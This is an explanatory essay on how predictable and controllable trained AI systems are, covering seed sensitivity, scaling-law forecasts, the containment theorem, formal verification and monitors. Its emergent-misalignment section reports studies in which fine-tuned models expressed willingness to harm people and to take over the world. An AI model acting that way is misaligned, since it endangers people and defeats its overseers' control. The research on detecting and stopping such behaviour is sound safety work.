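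This works because there is only one path to follow. For ordinary text, the saved scores give the odds of each alternative word, but they don't show what the model would have written after it. Testers have to run the model from that point to find out, and there are soon too many paths to try them all. They can sample the paths and estimate how often the model does something dangerous on the prompts they have chosen. How accurate that estimate is for the prompts customers will write next month depends on how closely those prompts resemble the ones tested.

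## The same training recipe, several runs: what repeats and what does not

Tests like these take a model's weights as given, but developers don't choose those weights directly. They choose the training data, a training objective, and settings such as network size and training length. Training then determines the weights, as it did in Samuel's checkers program. When developers dislike what a model does, they can rarely identify the responsible weights and correct them by hand, so they change the recipe, train again and see how the new model behaves. How much control this gives them depends on whether the same recipe produces much the same model each time, and on how well anyone can predict what a new recipe will produce.

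### Training as an iterated map

Training needs a measure of error, which engineers call the loss. A language model's loss is low when it predicts the next token well. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all such training, repeats one step many thousands of times. It works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

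θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(θ(t), B(t))

θ is the list of weights, and g is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. B(t) is the batch, the small set of training examples the program uses at step t.

This has the same form as the rule for Turing's wheel, with the weights as the state and the batches as the input. Farid points out that the map is deterministic if every step uses all the training data, and random if each step uses a randomly drawn batch. In practice a seed fixes the batches too, so the run is deterministic apart from rounding.

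The random starting weights are literally initial conditions. The order of the data is technically an input, but the random seed fixes it before the run begins, so changing the order has much the same effect as changing the starting weights. Rounding can also differ between runs, which changes the weights very slightly at each step.

Training is easy to predict when there is a single weight w and the loss is 5w². The slope is 10w, so each step multiplies w by 1 − 10η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.19 the factor is −0.9, and w shrinks towards the best value, zero, wherever it started. At 0.21 the factor is −1.1, and w grows in size without limit. The boundary between success and failure is exactly 0.2, and below it any error in the starting weight dies away.

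### A fractal boundary

In real networks the boundary is much less regular. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, trained a tiny network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights on 272 random examples. Most of his experiments used all the data at every step, so training was deterministic. He varied the learning rate of each of the two layers and coloured each pair of rates by whether training converged or diverged. He then zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time and retraining the network for every point in a new 4,096 by 4,096 image.

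New detail kept appearing at every scale, across more than ten orders of magnitude. A boundary with this property is a fractal. A smooth curve has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries had dimensions from 1.17 to 1.98, according to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which looks for similar boundaries in the kind of network used for language models. Close to such a boundary, two learning rates that agree to nine digits can have opposite results.

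Even simple loss functions can produce a fractal trainability boundary. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) adds a cosine ripple to such functions. The boundary stays simple while the ripple is small, but becomes fractal once the ripple is large enough that the loss no longer curves upwards everywhere.

This matters less for control than it might seem, because the result concerns only whether training converges, and only for settings near the boundary between success and failure. Well inside the successful region, neighbouring settings all work. Sohl-Dickstein also notes that some stretches of the boundary are not fractal, for instance where the first layer hardly trains. Developers have a reason to go near the boundary, because the best settings usually lie close to it. But they can easily spot a diverging run from its loss, stop it, and start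 again with a lower learning rate.

### One digit in one weight

Successful training runs can still produce different networks. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten categories. They then trained it again, changing only one weight in the first layer by the smallest amount the number format allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

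After one pass through the training photographs, the two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points. After two passes the gap was 2.33 points, and after three it was 10.42. By the end of training, after 500 passes, the gap had almost closed, with one network at 90.0% and the other at 90.12%.

The researchers also trained 100 networks for each of several sources of variation, such as the starting weights, the order of the data or the rounding in the graphics software. Each source had nearly the same effect. Accuracy varied by about a quarter of a percentage point, but any two networks gave different answers on 10 to 11% of the test photographs. Each network got about 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs wrong, but the errors were often on different photographs. Changing a single digit caused about as much variation as any of these sources. The source hardly mattered because any change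 to the weights sets off the same instability. The instability did not occur in models with a single layer, where the altered run stayed close to the original throughout.

To find out when in training this sensitivity arises, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a 20-layer network on the same photographs. At a chosen moment they copied it, disturbed one copy, and trained both copies to the end with the same batches in the same order. They then mixed the two final sets of weights in varying proportions. The two networks lie in the same valley of the loss if every mixture has a low loss, and in different valleys if the loss rises in between.

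At the very start of training, changing one weight reliably sent the copies into different valleys. After 0.5% of training, the same disturbances had a much smaller effect. Halfway through training, only very large disturbances, about a tenth the size of the original random weights, had any effect. A network's units can be reordered without changing what it computes, so the team checked whether the copies differed only in this way. Reordering the units to match did not remove the rise in loss, so the networks had probably learned different functions.

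Although the paper's title borrows from Lorenz, training in this experiment was sensitive to its starting point but not chaotic in the strict sense. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially. Using a wider, shallower network and raising the learning rate more slowly at the start each made training less sensitive, but the two together did not eliminate the sensitivity.

The two experiments differed in method and in what they measured, which may explain why their results on timing seem to conflict. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for 50 of the 500 passes, then let the training vary until the end. The final accuracies still differed almost as much as if everything had varied from the start. Kwok and colleagues instead made one disturbance and then kept everything the same. Two networks in the same valley can still answer individual questions differently, so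 the two measures can give different results. The valley therefore seems to be settled very early, while particular answers can change for much longer.

Companies often fine-tune an already trained model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for some purpose. Fine-tuning is far less sensitive than training from random weights, but longer initial training does not always reduce this sensitivity. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT taken from different points in its training, the most heavily trained version was the most sensitive on two of the tasks.

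### Forecasting the loss

None of this stops developers from forecasting the loss of a large model very accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is the best-known case. Shortly after the main training run began, and without using any results from it, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on a body of its own computer code that was not in the training data. It used a scaling law, a formula that relates loss L to the amount of computation C:

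L(C) = aC^b + c

The company fitted a, b and c to smaller models trained in the same way, with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards a floor, c, as computation grows.

In an invented example, runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation end with losses of about 3.00, 2.59 and 2.26. Fitting the formula loss = aCᵇ + c to these values, where C is the amount of computation, gives a = 2, b = −0.1 and c = 1. For a run with a million units, 10,000 times the largest of the three, the formula predicts a loss of 1.50. OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 was close to the actual result, and OpenAI described GPT-4 as its first large model whose training performance it could accurately predict.

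Loss is an average over a great many tokens, so differences between runs on particular tokens largely cancel out. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) rescaled the loss curves of networks of different sizes and found that they matched more closely than expected from the usual estimates of noise. With settings that did not suit the change in size, the curves separated, even where the final losses were almost identical. A developer could use such a separation as an early sign that something in the recipe is wrong.

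The regularity is partly engineered. OpenAI wrote that it designed its training methods to behave predictably at many scales, because adjusting a very large run by trial and error is not feasible. Professional pinball players do something similar when they keep the ball where its path is easy to predict.

### Ten runs of the same language model

Testing whether language models' results also repeat from seed to seed takes a lot of computing, because each model has to be trained many times. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared 50 runs, with ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same text, but the seed changed the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches.

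Models of the same size generally improved at the same stages of training and finished with similar scores on multiple-choice tests. But as with the photographs, their individual answers matched only moderately. Their agreement was about 0.5 on Cohen's κ, which is 1 when two models always give the same answer and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. On questions with four options that the models choose equally often, a κ of 0.5 would mean that two models give the same answer about 62% of the time.

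The exceptions were two of the ten largest models, whose loss suddenly jumped during training and whose scores ended well below those of the other eight. Statistics of their weights had departed from the normal pattern long before the scores fell, so a developer monitoring those statistics might have had a warning. But when van der Wal and colleagues tried to predict final scores from unfinished runs, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which time a developer has already paid for most of the run.

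The study shows that training can be consistent across seeds, but two of the ten runs at the largest size tested failed. Those ten runs are a poor basis for estimating how often training fails in the largest language models, which have thousands of times as many weights.

### When the loss does not predict the skill

Users care about whether a model can write a working program or answer a medical question, not about its loss. OpenAI also tried to forecast this kind of ability for GPT-4, using a set of programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and used the results of models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the problems in each group. The predictions were mostly good, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method only works if the smaller models sometimes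 solve the problems, so it cannot forecast a skill that none of them has.

Some trends reversed. Earlier models had done worse as they grew larger on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which a model must judge whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 did better, whereas anyone extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how common such irregularities are. They used an earlier study of language models on 46 tasks and tested whether the score on each task followed a simple curve as the loss fell. Scores did so on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy or showed too little trend to extrapolate.

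Small changes of method could also change the pattern. One test of common sense gave an irregular trend in one study and a clean trend in another that used the same training text but a different set-up, including a different number of answer choices. One training dataset looked better for a question-answering task when researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but another looked better when they measured it on computer code.

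The relationship between loss and capabilities may be firmer than these results suggest. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues in which models trained on the same data to the same loss had the same capabilities, even when they differed in size, design and settings. This would explain some of the trouble Lourie and colleagues had when comparing datasets. But it doesn't solve the forecasting problem, because knowing that two models with a loss of 2.0 will score alike doesn't give the score of a model with a loss of 1.5 if nobody has trained one. Lourie and colleagues think better methods may eventually make such forecasts reliable, just as better methods made neural network training reliable.

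### Emergent misalignment

Developers know they want to forecast test scores, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues found a change in behaviour that few people would have thought to look for. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. As Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) recount in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. The training examples contained no such statements, and the same model trained on secure code did not behave this way. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

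In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) call this effect surprising because people would describe the training task ("producing insecure code") so differently from the result ("being generally evil"). They got the same effect by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers had a similar effect, although a reward carries far less information than a worked example.

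Researchers now have a partial explanation. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the harmful training and found a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern in the original model made the model misbehave, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed the misbehaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds such a structure in a model before any harmful training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates similar patterns in four other models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, a model has already learned to imitate malicious characters from ordinary text, and training on a narrow set of bad examples makes it more inclined to do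 so everywhere.

How often this happens varies a great deal. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, where it worked, and on 12 open models. They trained each open model on secure and on insecure code, with two seeds, and had it complete 240 neutral sentences. Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The table gives the drop in the average score caused by insecure rather than secure code:

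| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models did not show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein count only the top two as consistent cases, both with more than 200 billion weights. This classification makes the difference between seeds look sharper than it is, because a drop of 1.02 in one model counts as misalignment but a drop of 0.99 in another does not. Two seeds are also too few to measure how much the seed matters. But a developer who tested only the first seed of Llama-3.1-70B could reasonably have concluded that the recipe was safe, even though the second seed produced misalignment.

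Some of the variation comes from how researchers measure misalignment. In the original study, the rate was about 20% on eight questions picked for their interesting answers and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that rates also depend on which model judges the answers and where researchers set the threshold. They found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports experiments that produced misalignment, but the results were so sensitive to minor features of the training data that the researchers doubt they reflect a stable change inside the model. The persona studies count against that doubt, because adding or removing one internal pattern controlled the behaviour in several models, which would be unlikely if the behaviour were only an accident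 of the data. There is good evidence that the effect is real, but only weak evidence for any particular rate.

### Catching it during training

Developers can avoid much emergent misalignment without forecasting it exactly. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the models during fine-tuning, which took about 40 steps, and found that the models usually learned to write insecure code well before they began to misbehave elsewhere. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have produced a model that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code by training on about 200 harmless examples.

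This is feedback control of the training process, and the feedback is necessary because the right moment to stop depends on the run. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe copy came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other, so a developer who used the first run's stopping point for the second would have stopped too late. The method also works only for faults that somebody measures. Schreiber and Goldstein knew which fault to measure because Betley and colleagues had already found it.

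### Why trained models surprise their developers

Runs with different seeds differ because training is sensitive to initial conditions, and more precise computation can remove only the differences caused by rounding. Summers and Dinneen could switch off the variation in their graphics software, which reduced speed by about 15%, and the same seed then gave the same network every time. A different seed still gives a different network, however precise the computation, because training starts from a different point. This kind of unpredictability is also the easiest to manage, because a developer can release the model they have trained and tested, regardless of what another seed would have produced. It becomes a problem again when they retrain the model or rely on one small run to forecast a large one.

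A model can have exactly the predicted loss and still get an unexpected score on a test, because nobody has a reliable formula for turning a loss into a score. Computing the loss more precisely would not help. Researchers need more runs to compare, or an explanation of why some skills improve smoothly and others suddenly.

Behaviour outside the training data raises a different problem, because the data may not determine it at all. Suppose that the training examples are three points at which x and y are both 1, both 2 and both 3. The rule y = x fits them perfectly, and so does

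y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

At x = 4 the first rule gives 4 and the second gives 10. Both have a loss of exactly zero, so computing the loss more precisely can't show which one training will find. Similarly, a model that only writes insecure code and a model that writes insecure code and also wishes people harm could fit Betley's examples equally well. Exact arithmetic would make training produce the same model each time the run is repeated, but it would not let a developer predict which one.

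Repeating a run with several seeds helps to tell these causes apart. If a fault appears with only some seeds, sensitivity is at least part of the cause. DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned with both seeds, so a chance difference in starting conditions probably does not explain its misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer one harmful fine-tuning to a better outcome by changing how the learning rate varied over time. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and was clearly better aligned overall, which also suggests that the result was not due to chance in the path training took.

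In the same study, Zhang and colleagues could partly predict how well aligned a model's answers to the test questions would be after the harmful fine-tuning, using its internal activity on those questions beforehand. They did this by looking inside the model, not by calculating more precisely. They also needed to have the test questions already, so they could not have used this method to foresee problems with kinds of question they had not thought to ask.

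## The containment theorem: exact knowledge of a program without a general forecast

Suppose a developer has finished training an AI, has every digit of the resulting program, knows exactly what input it will receive, and owns a computer that never makes an arithmetic error. There is then no small measurement error that could grow and spoil the forecast. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that even this much knowledge does not provide a general method for predicting what programs will do. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used that result in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) to argue that nobody can reliably contain an AI far more intelligent than people. The paper drew wide press attention when a journal published a revised version in 2021.

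### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, given any program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program gives you the answer only if it stops. If it is still running after a week, you can't tell from that whether it will stop in another minute or never.

Turing proved that no algorithm solves this problem for every program. Strachey (1965), a British computer scientist, gave a very short version of the proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*, having forgotten the one Turing once told him in a railway carriage:

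1. Suppose somebody has a program T that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it halts.
2. Write a program P that first runs T on P itself. If T answers that P halts, P goes into an endless loop. If T answers that P does not halt, P stops.
3. Whichever answer T gives about P is wrong, so T cannot exist.

The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly for every case. Particular cases may still be easy, or hard but solvable. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, the programs that write the most symbols before stopping among all those of the same size. The five-state record-holder wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but in 2021 it was still unknown whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases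 with a computer-checked proof that confirmed the record. No one method can work for machines of every size, and Alfonseca and colleagues note that the method has to become more complex without limit as the machines get bigger.

### From halting to harm

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends this to almost any yes-or-no question about what a program does. The question must be about the program's behaviour rather than its text, since it is easy to check, for example, whether a program has more than 100 lines. The answer must also be yes for some programs and no for others.

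Suppose a checker could always tell correctly whether a program returns the square of whatever number it receives. We could then find out whether any program A halts by writing a new program that takes a number n, runs A, discards the result and returns n². The new program squares numbers if A halts and returns nothing if A runs forever, so checking it would reveal whether A halts. No algorithm can do that for every A, so no such checker exists.

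The containment theorem puts harm in place of squaring. Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a function Harm(R, D), which decides whether program R will harm humans when it runs on input D, the state of the world. A second function, Control, blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it otherwise. They then define a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and input I and does two things:

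1. It runs T on I, in isolation from the outside world.
2. It carries out a procedure that harms humans.

HaltHarm reaches the second step only if T halts on I. Harm would therefore return "yes" for HaltHarm exactly when T halts on I, which would solve the halting problem. So no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input harms humans.

This result is about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and that it can take at least one harmful action. Predicting the machine in every situation would then require predicting every program.

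### What the theorem counts as containment

The 2021 version of the paper starts from a best case in which people have already contained the AI perfectly. The theorem is about whether they could then verify that the AI is safe to let out. It does not show that containment would fail, although the title suggests that no box would hold a superintelligence.

The theorem also sets a demanding standard, because Control has to allow every harmless program as well as block every harmful one. A guard that blocks everything is possible and perfectly safe. A more useful guard would let a program run only if somebody supplies a proof that it is safe. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends, even though finding one may be impossible. This guard would turn away many harmless programs but would never pass one that violates the formal definition of safety. Alfonseca and colleagues write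 that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate, but the errors of a guard like this can all be false alarms.

A monitor can also react to what a program does instead of forecasting it. Nobody has a general way to tell whether HaltHarm will reach its second step, but a monitor that blocks that step whenever it comes will prevent the harm every time. Outside the theorem, real harm doesn't come as a labelled instruction, so a monitor has to recognise it in time to block it.

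### Any program and a chosen program

Jaime Sevilla and John Burden made the best-known objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), written for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

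Sevilla and Burden also question the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any computation, but people have reasons for choosing the computations they do. Engineers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary subroutines. They add that complex programs may still have consequences that nobody foresees in practice, and that this is a serious source of risk.

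Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, point out that people make reliable calculators even though no general method can recognise which programs behave as calculators. The reasoning is the same as in the containment theorem, since somebody can write a program that adds correctly only if some other program halts.

They still think the theorem matters for AI, because anyone who claims that a system is safe has to show it, and a language model with external memory can in principle simulate any program. (They also make their own argument about an AI that tries to predict itself.) They are right about the burden of proof, but the ability to run any program is little evidence of danger, since every laptop has it. What those programs can affect once they run is more important. Many AI agents now write and run their own code, so their developers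 have not followed Sevilla and Burden's suggestion and need to restrict what that code can reach.

### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, prove a similar theorem about alignment. They assume there is already a "judge", a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every AI whether the judge would return true for all its outputs.

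Melo and colleagues draw a more constructive conclusion than Alfonseca and colleagues. Developers can start from a few components that they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. This yields infinitely many provably safe AI systems, although it leaves out many other safe ones. Melo and colleagues also want a guarantee that every such system halts. A neural network always halts when it computes a single output, because it performs a fixed number of operations. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may not, so they would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps.

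The published version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), also proposes giving the AI a goal that includes a penalty for running, which grows until it exceeds any possible reward. This is a weaker safeguard than the counter, which stops the agent whatever its goal is. The penalty works only if the AI really pursues the goal it was given, and training doesn't guarantee that it will.

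Halting also solves less than their title suggests. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs T on I for n steps, and gives a harmful output if T has stopped by then and a harmless one otherwise. This program always halts, but it gives a harmful output for some n exactly when T halts on I, so no algorithm can decide for every program of this type whether it is ever harmful. Safety becomes decidable only if the inputs are limited too, as they are in Melo and colleagues' example of a network with inputs of fixed length. They also say that a halting AI isn't necessarily aligned. Software already cuts off a language model's reply after a maximum number of tokens, and a reply can do harm well before it reaches that limit.

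In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) responds to Melo and colleagues. He accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but points out that the search may take hopelessly long. The same question for all possible finite configurations is again undecidable. He also argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a self-rewriting AI system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate.

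That conclusion is too strong, because his proof assumes a method of self-modification that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. A developer can instead allow only changes that come with a proof that the system will stay safe, or keep a fixed guard around the part that changes. Either way, the system can keep changing, though more slowly or within limits.

### Finite, but far too large to search

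As Lorenz noted, a deterministic program on a finite computer must eventually repeat itself if it doesn't stop. In principle this removes undecidability for that machine. In practice it gives very little help to anyone who plans to check the cases one by one. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of 1,000 tokens is

100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000

A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10^36 of them.

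A proof can cover every case without checking each one. Suppose a model outputs a number that is meant to be a probability, and a final line of code changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. The result lies between 0 and 1 for every one of the 10^5,000 prompts, whatever the model's billions of weights are. Melo and colleagues use the same example, and propose more generally to run the judge on each output and replace any it rejects with a harmless one. The guarantee then depends on the judge's accuracy, and nobody knows how to write a judge that recognises harm in general.

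### A program with a proof

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program satisfies a precise specification. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss it for superintelligence, partly because programmers would write its code in a language that can express any computation. But using such a language does not prevent a proof about a particular program.

The standard example is seL4, an operating system's kernel, or core, which controls what each program on a computer may access. Gerwin Klein and colleagues wrote it in about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 they announced a computer-checked proof that the C code does only what its specification allows. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes and that every request to it finishes, which settles the halting question for this program. It took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

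Klein and colleagues also assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware worked correctly. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to trust the compiler, but the proof still assumed correct hardware. In 2014, other researchers showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of an ordinary memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, a fault that no proof about the code rules out. A specification can also omit an important requirement, such as preventing one program from obtaining another's secrets by timing its actions.

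A further proof about seL4 shows that, if the system is set up correctly, a program running on it cannot alter memory without permission. This holds for any program, including one that rewrites itself. No general method can decide whether a program will ever try to overwrite another program's memory without permission, but on seL4 the attempt fails. The proof counts against Gumbau Mezquita's view that lasting guarantees require a system that has stopped changing.

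### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

A person writing a kernel can arrange the code to make a proof easier. A neural network's weights come from training, so a verifier has to work with them as they are.

One common method is to compute with ranges. Suppose a unit in a network subtracts y from x, where x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The result must lie between 0.5 and 0.9, so one calculation proves that it is positive for infinitely many inputs. However, the calculated ranges become too wide. If a later unit subtracts x from itself, the true answer is always 0, but a simple range calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, such overestimates can make the final range useless. Modern verifiers reduce them by tracking how the quantities depend on one another and splitting hard problems into smaller ones, which takes much more computation.

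The tasks in the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included checking properties of a network of about 13,000 weights that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, and of image classifiers with a few million weights. A typical property for the aircraft network is that one of its scores stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. For the classifiers, a typical property is that sufficiently small changes to the pixels of a given picture never change its label. A language model with a trillion weights is several hundred thousand times as large as these classifiers.

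Some researchers have proved facts about how transformers, the type of network used in language models, behave, but only for very small ones. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), worked with one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They proved a minimum accuracy for such a network across all possible inputs. Understanding how the network worked made the proofs shorter.

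The other obstacle, which more computing power would not remove, is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove, such as "the label does not change." The statement "the reply does not help anyone build a weapon" is too inexact to prove, and nobody has found a formula for it.

### Irreducible processes with predictable features

Even when a question is decidable, there may be no quick way to answer it. Turing's clockwork wheel allows a shortcut, since dividing 3,600 by three and taking the remainder gives its position after 3,600 clicks. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, argued in the 1980s that many processes allow no shortcut. He called them computationally irreducible, meaning that no method finds their outcome with substantially less work than running them step by step.

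His examples were cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. This is the table for the automaton known as Rule 110:

| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

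Given a suitable starting row, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so some questions about its future are undecidable. But one can prove by hand that the pattern 01010 never appears after the start. The 0 in the middle would have to come from 000, 111 or 100:

- If it came from 000, the cell to its left would come from 100 or 000 and be 0, where the pattern needs a 1.
- If it came from 111, the 1 to its left would have to come from 011. The first cell of the pattern would then come from 001 or 101 and be 1, where the pattern needs a 0.
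- If it came from 100, the 1 to its right would have to come from 001. The last cell would then come from 010 or 011 and be 1, where the pattern again needs a 0.

Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied such regularities systematically in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems* (2004) and a longer paper two years later. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a simpler rule that correctly predicts these values without the details inside the blocks. They found such a coarse-grained description for 240 of the 256 simplest automata, including Rule 110, though some of these descriptions discard nearly everything. They found none for the other 16, which include Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example of randomness.

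*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing's and Gödel's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. That may be true of its behaviour in full detail, but the feature people care about may still be predictable, since a controller may only need to know that some forbidden pattern never appears. Nobody has found a coarse-grained description of a large language model that guarantees harmful behaviour never appears, but irreducibility doesn't rule one out.

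### A developer who can choose

The theorem constrains anyone who has to judge programs that other people write. An app store that accepts submissions from anyone cannot have an automatic checker that rejects all the harmful programs and no others. Any such checker has to reject some harmless programs, let some harmful ones through, or leave some cases undecided.

A developer is in a better position, because they don't have to build or release a program that is too hard to analyze. If a design is too hard to verify, the developer can simplify it, put a verified guard around it or abandon it. The theorem allows all of this and rules out only a checker that can verify every design.

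At present, however, a developer who insisted on a full proof of safety could not release any large language model. The containment theorem doesn't rule out such a proof for a particular model, just as it doesn't rule one out for a calculator. But knowing every weight isn't enough to produce the proof, so developers have to rely on testing the model's behaviour and limiting what it can access.

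## A device that does the opposite of what is forecast

The checker in the containment theorem fails because it has to judge every possible program. A forecaster can also fail with one very simple program, if the program receives the forecast before it acts. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a red lamp and a green lamp. It takes in a forecast of which lamp it will light, and then lights the other one:

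| Forecast given to the box | Lamp it lights |
|---|---|
| Red | Green |
| Green | Red |

The box is as deterministic as Turing's wheel, and a switch and a few wires are enough to build one. But any forecast given to the box will be false. A bystander who hears the forecast can easily predict what the lamp will do, as long as they don't give that prediction to the box.

The box is also perfectly controllable, even though any forecast it receives will be false. An operator who wants the green lamp only has to tell it "red".

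Philosophers call this the paradox of predictability. If determinism is true, it seems that someone who knew enough could forecast what the box will do, but the box is designed to make that forecast wrong.

### The dispute from Scriven to Ismael

Scriven (1965) argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that keeping the forecast secret does not always solve the problem. He imagined a person who mainly wants to avoid doing what a forecaster predicts. This person knows what data the forecaster has, and has time to work out what follows from them. If the data implied a particular choice, the person would choose something else. The data must therefore imply either a false forecast or none. Scriven concluded that determinism allows us to explain an action afterwards, but not always to predict it.

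In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson pointed out that this proof needs both people to finish their calculations. Suppose the forecaster has to simulate the other person's reasoning, and so needs one second more computing time than that person uses. The other person has to simulate the forecaster, and likewise needs one second more than the forecaster uses. They can't both have enough time, so whoever can compute for longer succeeds. For any forecaster, there could be someone too fast for that forecaster to predict, but it doesn't follow that there could be someone whom no forecaster could predict.

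Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, removed this race by requiring the forecaster to reveal the forecast at a fixed time before the choice. Speed then makes no difference. They let P be the forecast and A the action, each either 0 or 1. In a deterministic universe, the starting state and the laws already fix both P and A. For the forecast to be true, it must also be the case that

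P = A

Nothing guarantees that P and A will match. With the box, A is always the opposite of P, so the condition P = A becomes P = not-P, which has no solution. An observer outside the universe doesn't have this problem, because the universe's laws don't have to produce the observer's forecast.

More knowledge would not help a forecaster whose forecast is fed to the box. Suppose a forecasting machine prints "red" whenever it can't find a true answer. Everyone can then work out that the box will light green, and so can the machine. But if the machine printed "green", the box would light red.

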